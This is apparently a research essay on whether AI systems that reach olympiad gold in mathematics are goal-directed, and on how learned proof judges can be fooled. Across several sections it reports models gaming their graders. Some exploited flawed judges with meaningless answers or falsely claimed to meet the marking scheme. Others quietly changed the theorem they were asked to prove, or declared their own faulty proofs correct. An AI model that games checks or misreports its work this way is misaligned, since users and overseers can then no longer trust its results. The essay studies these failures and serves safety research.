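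Nothing known about the olympiad models contradicts Ngo's view, but their results can't refute Yudkowsky's either, because he had accepted that such a system was possible. He thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't agentic than to build other powerful systems safely. He said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach would save the world, people should try to find it by building a "shallow mind", which would combine a huge number of memorised patterns with very deep search.

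Yudkowsky denied that such a system could do the work he thought necessary to prevent a catastrophe, such as designing nanotechnology. When Ngo suggested using AI for AI safety research, Yudkowsky replied that this would be even more dangerous.

The 2025 models also differ from the prover Yudkowsky had in mind, which would produce proofs that a machine can check. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky considered science riskier partly because people have to understand and judge the results. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was one factor, and added that science also involves forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments. People have to understand and judge a prose proof too, since it has to persuade its reader, but writing one doesn't involve real-world hypotheses or experiments.

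The 2025 models are also general language models, so they accept any request in words, such as one for a business plan, while AlphaProof works only in Lean. Yudkowsky's reply about the hypothetical planner therefore applies much better to the 2025 models than to AlphaProof, even though AlphaProof has the more obvious planning machinery. OpenAI also used the reinforcement learning system behind its olympiad model to build an agent that acts on real websites.

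Shah and Yudkowsky also discussed whether a system could aim at properties of its plans instead of outcomes in the world. Ngo had proposed this as a safer design, and a valid proof is a good example of such a target. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky replied that such designs are possible but tend to weaken consequentialist reasoning. The olympiad models showed no obvious weakness of this kind. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a valid proof is the entire desired result. In other domains, a plan can have every property its designers asked for and still go wrong when someone carries it out.

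The same difference limits an argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which reports a conversation about why planning seems dangerous even in a system that never acts. One participant, John, says the problem lies in the difficulty of the search itself, and that people mistakenly look for it in an AI that makes decisions. A powerful plan is dangerous because it is hard to specify which powerful plans would be acceptable. Proofs don't have this problem, because any valid proof of the right statement is acceptable, however hard it was to find. So difficulty alone doesn't make a search dangerous, and it also matters how much the person who sets the target has left unsaid.

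The results count against the strong claim that any system able to do hard intellectual work must have goals about the world. Yudkowsky didn't make that claim about theorem-proving. Soares came closer to making it, but he was writing about long tasks in an unpredictable world, not tasks like an olympiad paper.

### What the two sides expected

Paul Christiano thought an olympiad gold would do little to settle such questions. When he published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in 2022, he wrote that the outcome wouldn't bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", because he thought they were both optimistic about similar methods for theorem-proving. A gold would mainly change his view of how soon and how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, and he expected to raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to about 50%.

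No olympiad score would settle most of the other critics' disagreements with Yudkowsky. Shah agreed with him that plans with a large impact on the world require consequentialist reasoning. He was more optimistic because he thought partial safeguards might work until AI is capable enough to help end the danger, the reasoning might end up aimed at a good enough goal without much effort, and people might coordinate to avoid the riskiest projects.

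Byrnes's review suggests two more ways to avoid the danger, besides building an AI that also wants to act with integrity. Developers might build an AI whose wants don't lead it to turn against people in unfamiliar situations, or they might keep humans in the loop and never build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own. None of these possibilities depends on whether a model can solve an olympiad problem.

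Still, not everyone expected the 2025 systems. Christiano had thought a gold unlikely. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that his shallow theorem-prover would work, and he suspected that simply making language models larger wouldn't teach them the deeper patterns of problem-solving.

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI had met several grand challenges, such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected. AlphaProof fits that pattern, but a more general model then outscored it, which is mildly surprising on Ngo's view. However, a system can handle a wider range of subjects without being more inclined to pursue goals.

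More fundamentally, Yudkowsky's claim is hard to test. Ngo worried that consequentialism might be too imprecise a concept for reliable predictions, and asked what successful predictions people had made with it in advance. Yudkowsky replied that the concept is more like probability theory than Newton's theory of gravity. On that view, the right question is whether a particular system fits the concept.

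His discussion of cats shows why this makes the claim hard to refute. A cat may have no identifiable part that searches for ways to catch a mouse. Past successes and failures have adjusted many small reflexes, which together steer the cat towards the mouse. Yudkowsky still counts the whole cat as a "baby consequentialist". By the same standard, a language model that reliably reaches correct proofs could count as one even if researchers found no planning inside it. But if the claim fits both a network that plans and one that doesn't, finding planning inside a network is little evidence for the claim.

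The results bear on one disagreement about how goal-directed thinking develops. Shah expected the shallow rules in AI systems to become gradually less shallow, and thought that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Reasoning models seem to have developed gradually so far. For example, o3 took over some of the testing that a scaffold had done for its predecessor. Yudkowsky may not object, since the supplement to his book also describes a gradual transition from memorised rules to planning.

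The results do little to decide between Yudkowsky and his critics, because the two sides' expectations about theorem-proving overlapped. They disagree mostly about what happens when powerful systems act in the world.

### Measuring goal-directedness

An olympiad score mainly measures what a system can do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring how far a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. The researchers first estimate a model's abilities from small subtasks, then give it a larger task that combines those subtasks and compare its performance with what its abilities should allow. For example, a model isn't fully goal-directed if it can make accurate estimates by measuring something many times but stops after a few measurements when the estimate is part of a larger job.

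Huang and Yang's result looks like such a shortfall, because the models could find and repair errors when the scaffold told them to but didn't do this well enough on their own. If so, they had more mathematical ability than goal-directedness. But Gemini, at least, also ran short of reasoning tokens. A proper test would be to give the model enough tokens to write and check its proof, then see whether it checks without being told to.

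*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of the network's internal states. The researchers change the agent's environment in controlled ways and give it tasks with several goals, to see whether it keeps pursuing a goal. This is closer to Soares's idea of wanting, which is about reaching the same target despite different obstacles. The method would be hard to apply to proofs, because researchers often judge an agent by comparing its actions with the best possible ones, and nobody can compute the best next line of an unfinished proof.

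These measurements don't settle whether a model has goals. The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) suggests there may be no objective answer. It also matters whether the scaffold counts as part of the system. A commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argued that wanting is a spectrum and that suitably trained and prompted language models do want things, especially inside a scaffold. That fits Huang and Yang's loop, where the persistence came from the model and the program together.

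### Experiments that could decide more

Researchers could use Nvidia's specialist mathematics models to test whether learning to prove theorems makes a model more persistent on other kinds of task. They could give these models and the original general model the same practical tasks with unexpected obstacles, such as a missing file or a server that won't start. They would also need a control model trained for just as long on easy proofs, to separate the effect of hard problems from the effect of extra training.

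If the specialists worked around more obstacles than the control did, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. It would suggest that training on hard problems produces a general habit of pursuing targets, as the comparison with red and blue cars predicts. If models learned to solve much harder mathematical problems without becoming more persistent in practical tasks, that would favour Ngo's view that mathematical ability can grow separately from goals about the world.

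The specialists might also become more persistent within each task but drop the target as soon as the task ended. Both sides could accept that result, so it would not settle the argument about risk. Researchers would then have to test whether goals last across tasks, for example by letting a model leave notes for later sessions and checking whether it used them to pursue something nobody had asked for. If Soares is right, this should become more common as models get better at long tasks. For any of these tests to be fair, both sides would need to write down their predictions first, as Ngo asked Yudkowsky to do in 2021.

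## What changes when the judge of a proof is itself a language model?

AlphaProof's search ended when Lean accepted a proof, and persuasive writing could not affect whether Lean accepted it. Systems that write proofs in prose need a different goal test, and in the openly described gold-level systems a language model provides it. This puts the standard for success inside a network, which looks like a step towards the network having a goal. It also means that a wrong proof can now pass if it is persuasive enough.

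### Where the check happens

| Where the check happens | Example | What ends the search | How a wrong proof can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a fixed program | AlphaProof with Lean | Lean accepts the whole proof | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| In a panel of models | Nvidia's 2026 system | 16 perfect scores from two specialists, which also write proofs | Both specialists miss the same error |
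| In a separate call to the same model | Huang and Yang's loop | Five passes in a row | The model overlooks the same error when writing and when checking |
| In the chain of thought | A model working alone | The model decides that it has finished | The model misjudges its own proof |

A persuasive but invalid proof won't pass Lean, but Lean checks only the formal statement it is given. AlphaProof could not exploit this at the 2024 olympiad because people had written the formal statements. Other systems have more control over what gets checked. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write code in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks programs against a written specification. The paper warns that reward can rise partly because of changes to the problem that the anti-cheating checks miss. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic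 RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls program verifiers "an unusually honest source of reward", but its reward includes an integrity audit that can override the verifier's result.

Models that write proofs in prose can also change the problem they were asked to solve. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system for research-level mathematics. While building it, the team saw models alter a quantifier, strengthen an assumption, or prove a special case and present it as the original theorem. They added a word-by-word comparison with the original statement to catch such changes.

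Altering the problem is therefore a risk with any judge, but persuasion is a risk only when the judge can be wrong about the proof itself. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, recommends checking proofs with a source that the prover "cannot satisfy by agreement", such as a proof assistant.

### Is an internal standard a goal?

AlphaProof's network measured progress by estimating how many steps a proof still needed, while Lean determined whether the proof was complete. A model that writes and judges proofs in prose has to represent both progress and what counts as a finished proof. Shao and colleagues say they wanted to make DeepSeek's model "explicitly aware of its reward function", so that it could maximise the reward through "deliberate reasoning rather than blind trial-and-error". Their generator drafts a proof, checks it against the verifier's standard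 and tries to repair any faults before it answers.

DeepSeek's generator on its own nearly fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Best-of-n fits that definition only if the scaffold counts as part of the system.

OpenAI's olympiad model also seemed to track its own progress. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that he couldn't follow the mathematics but could tell from the chain of thought how confident the model was. It wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and added question marks when it wasn't. Sheryl Hsu remembered many remarks like "Seems hard". These remarks may reflect an internal estimate of progress, though they could also be partly verbal habit.

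A sceptic can reply that the procedure is still to write, check and revise, and that only the location of the check has changed, from Lean to a network. Few people would say that AlphaProof wants to prove theorems, and replacing Lean with a less reliable check inside the model gives no obvious reason to say that the model does.

The standard a model applies when judging proofs also depends partly on its instructions. DeepSeek put its marking rules in the generator's prompt, and Nvidia's models marked proofs on one scale during the search and on another when choosing what to submit. Similarly, an examiner can apply any marking scheme the exam board supplies without caring which candidates pass.

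The sceptic is right that a grading habit isn't a preference, but it still matters whether the check is inside or outside the model. Unlike Lean's rules, a learned standard can shift during training, and nobody can read it directly from the network's parameters. It can also affect every line as the model writes, whereas an outside judge can assess only what the model has already written. An internal standard is therefore one part of what a goal would need, though a model can have the standard without having the goal.

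To test whether the standard works as a preference, researchers would need a case where the judge would accept an incorrect proof. They could tell a model that the judge never checks a certain kind of step, then see whether it submits a proof that it would itself mark as faulty. If it does, it is aiming at acceptance. If it declines even when that lowers its reward, that would be some evidence that it prefers correct proofs. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a gold-level model, but studies of how models behave with fallible judges are relevant to whether models aim for correctness or acceptance.

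### Training on what convinces the judge

A learned verifier also rewards the wrong proofs it accepts, and this does more harm on harder problems. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. If half of 100 attempts are correct, training rewards 45 correct proofs and two or three wrong ones. If only two of the 100 are correct, training rewards about two correct proofs and five wrong ones, so it mostly strengthens whatever made the wrong ones pass.

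An experiment with simpler judges supports this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model using language models as judges, which compared its final answers with reference answers. Some of these judges accepted meaningless replies, such as a lone bracket. The model learned to exploit such flaws only on hard problems, where a fake answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. It did so only in runs where the researchers had taught it to produce the fake answers occasionally, so a loophole does no harm in training until the model happens to produce an answer that uses it.

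A model can exploit a language-model judge with text that resembles a proof. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against a judge with a marking scheme increasingly claimed to have met the scheme's requirements, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. Its average score was 0.83 from the original judge but 0.42 from a judge instructed to look for such shortcuts. Late in training, all eight responses received full marks on 41% of the prompts, so the scores no longer separated good responses from bad ones on those prompts.

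Proofs often fail in a similar way without any evidence of gaming. An and colleagues found that models skipped the hardest step with a phrase like "clearly, X holds" while explaining routine steps at length. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audits eight faulty proofs and traces every failure to "premise smuggling", in which the proof relies on something it hasn't established. The errors were concentrated in a few claims that the rest of the argument depended on. A judge that reads for general plausibility can easily miss such an error, and training against that judge would tend to preserve the errors it misses.

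In the most direct check of whether a model trained to write proofs had learned to exploit its grader, Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator read a sample of proofs by QED-Nano, their small model, and compare verdicts with Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems and found no clear evidence of exploitation. The one large disagreement was over a solution to problem 2 of the 2025 olympiad, a long calculation with an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team doubted that QED-Nano was gaming the grader there, because other models had often tried similar calculations.

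The evaluator belonged to the team and read only a sample, but there is other evidence that the improvement was real. GPT-OSS-20B judged the proofs during training, while Gemini graded QED-Nano's proofs before and after reinforcement learning. Gemini's marks on one set of proof problems rose from 33% to 45%, which would have been unlikely if QED-Nano had merely learned the training judge's weaknesses. On another set they hardly changed, from 39.5% to 40%.

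Human graders also gave full marks to many proofs from the larger systems, which DeepSeek and Nvidia trained against learned judges. The method has a weakness, because a learned judge can accept a proof that is convincing but wrong, but it has still produced correct proofs at olympiad level. The risk should be greater on problems where the model rarely finds a correct proof and people are slower to notice a wrong one.

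### When the judges agree and are wrong

The clearest example of judges accepting a wrong proof comes from Nvidia's development run, where one proof received full marks in all 24 judgments even though a counterexample refuted its answer. The proof wrongly assumed that rearranging columns would not change the problem.

Those 24 judgments are much weaker evidence than 24 independent opinions, because all three versions of Nvidia's model came from the same original. The outside jury, which Moshkov and colleagues assembled from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, gave the proof no points. No voting rule within Nvidia's panel could have rejected this proof without also rejecting correct proofs with the same marks. Lean would have rejected the column step, because a false claim has no valid proof.

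The search favours convincing errors because it keeps producing proofs until one passes. The proof in this case passed in the sixth round, by which point the search could have produced up to 1,344. With enough attempts, a good but imperfect judge can pass a convincing false proof even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and nothing in this case suggests that it was.

The outside jury overrated the proofs for problems 3 and 6 of the 2026 olympiad, just as Nvidia's own models had. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification. It is worrying because the jury came from three other companies and its procedure uses the lowest of the judges' scores. Using judges from different developers evidently helps with some errors but not others.

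However, the mistake was only about two points across both problems, and Nvidia's panel never accepted either proof as complete. Part of the difference may arise because the model judges didn't have the marking scheme, which sets how much credit an unfinished idea earns. If so, the models may have overestimated the value of incomplete work rather than missed a specific false step. The column-symmetry proof is a clearer case of misjudgment, because its answer was wrong.

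Larger tests show that a model judge's reliability depends heavily on its task. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs by language models, which former olympiad contestants and others of similar standard marked correct or incorrect. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human ones 89% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 90% of the time.

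Language-model judges did less well on a harder test. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official-quality solutions to the 2025 USAMO, each designed to lose a particular number of points. None of the 20 models tested matched the experts' marks as closely as two experts matched each other. The models had to give a mark from 0 to 7 instead of a simple verdict, and the proofs were otherwise polished, so their style gave little sign of the errors. A model trained to write convincingly might produce similar proofs.

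People can be convinced by wrong proofs too, so some apparent grading mistakes by the strongest models are really mistakes in the human marking. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human experts had marked correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the experts had missed in nine of them, and a minor one in another nine. Its other two objections were nonsense. By contrast, 18 of 20 objections from a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, were nonsense.

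Model judges can also be too strict about what a proof leaves out. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that model judges marked university-level proofs in complex analysis more harshly than human experts did, because they penalised standard steps that the experts let pass. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checking agent that failed to validate a correct proof in three runs, mainly because the proof relied on an unstated convention. Training against such judges would encourage models to spell everything out, which is a fairly harmless way of writing for the judge.

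### Judging one's own proof

A model's judgment is least reliable when it assesses a proof it has just written. Before DeepSeek rewarded honest self-assessment, its generator tended to declare its own faulty proofs correct, even though the separate verifier easily found the flaws. An and colleagues saw the same tendency when one session both wrote and checked a proof. Using separate calls to the same model for writing and checking helped, but the checker still missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs more often than the researchers wanted.

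Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they compared were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83% of the proofs in the whole test set.

DeepSeek's observation also bears on whether an internal standard is a goal, because a model can evidently recognise a correct proof without being guided by that ability. The generator starts from the verifier's weights, so it probably had much of the skill needed to find the flaws. Yet it didn't apply that skill to its own work until training rewarded accurate self-assessment.

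A model can judge its own proofs well with the right procedure. In its final form, QED gives the checker only the problem and the finished proof, not the reasoning that led to it, and checks the statement and citations separately from the logic. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, the system wrote 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and human experts confirmed all 17. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because even if the system were wrong about one in ten of the proofs it accepts, there would be a 17% chance that all 17 were correct.

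### What the refusal on problem 6 shows

OpenAI's model wrote "No answer" to problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, which is the best-known example of honest self-assessment by a gold-level system. Such admissions were rare at the time. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 wrong solutions shortly before the contest and found that models admitted failure in only 114. All but five of those came from OpenAI's o3, so the company's models may already have admitted failure more often than others.

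The refusal is evidence that, at least on this problem, the system's goal test didn't accept an argument merely because the system had nothing better. Even after a lot of computation, the system didn't settle for the answer of 4,048 tiles, which had misled Gemini. Each attempt was another chance to produce a false proof that looked good enough to submit, so a refusal after long work is more impressive than one after a brief try.

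OpenAI's system also gave up a chance of partial credit. Nvidia's 2026 system submitted its best attempt at each of the two problems it failed to solve, and earned a point on each. The olympiad doesn't penalise wrong proofs, so a contestant trying only to maximise its score would do the same. OpenAI's system evidently wasn't trying only to maximise its score.

But this doesn't establish that the model preferred honesty. A training penalty for wrong proofs could have produced the same response, as could a scaffold rule to submit nothing when no attempt scored highly enough. OpenAI hasn't said which part of the system made the decision. If Hsu's recollection is representative, the final answer at least agreed with the doubts in the chain of thought, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the chain of thought.

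A single refusal is also weak evidence of how often the model would refuse when it should. The system was right about its own success on all six problems, but a system that always claimed success would have been right about five of them. Brown said only that the model would acknowledge not knowing "at least more frequently". He gave one other example, a problem that a Stanford mathematician had sent him with each new reasoning model. The latest model still couldn't solve it, but this time it recognised that it couldn't.

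A good test has to count unnecessary refusals as well as false claims, since a model could avoid every false claim by never answering. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives models incomplete proofs in which some gaps can be filled and others can't. A model can return nothing if it thinks a gap is impossible to fill. The test records an error if the model gives up on a gap that can be filled or claims to fill one that can't. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect record on MathArena's false statements doesn't show how often it gives up on something it could have proved, because that test contains only false statements.
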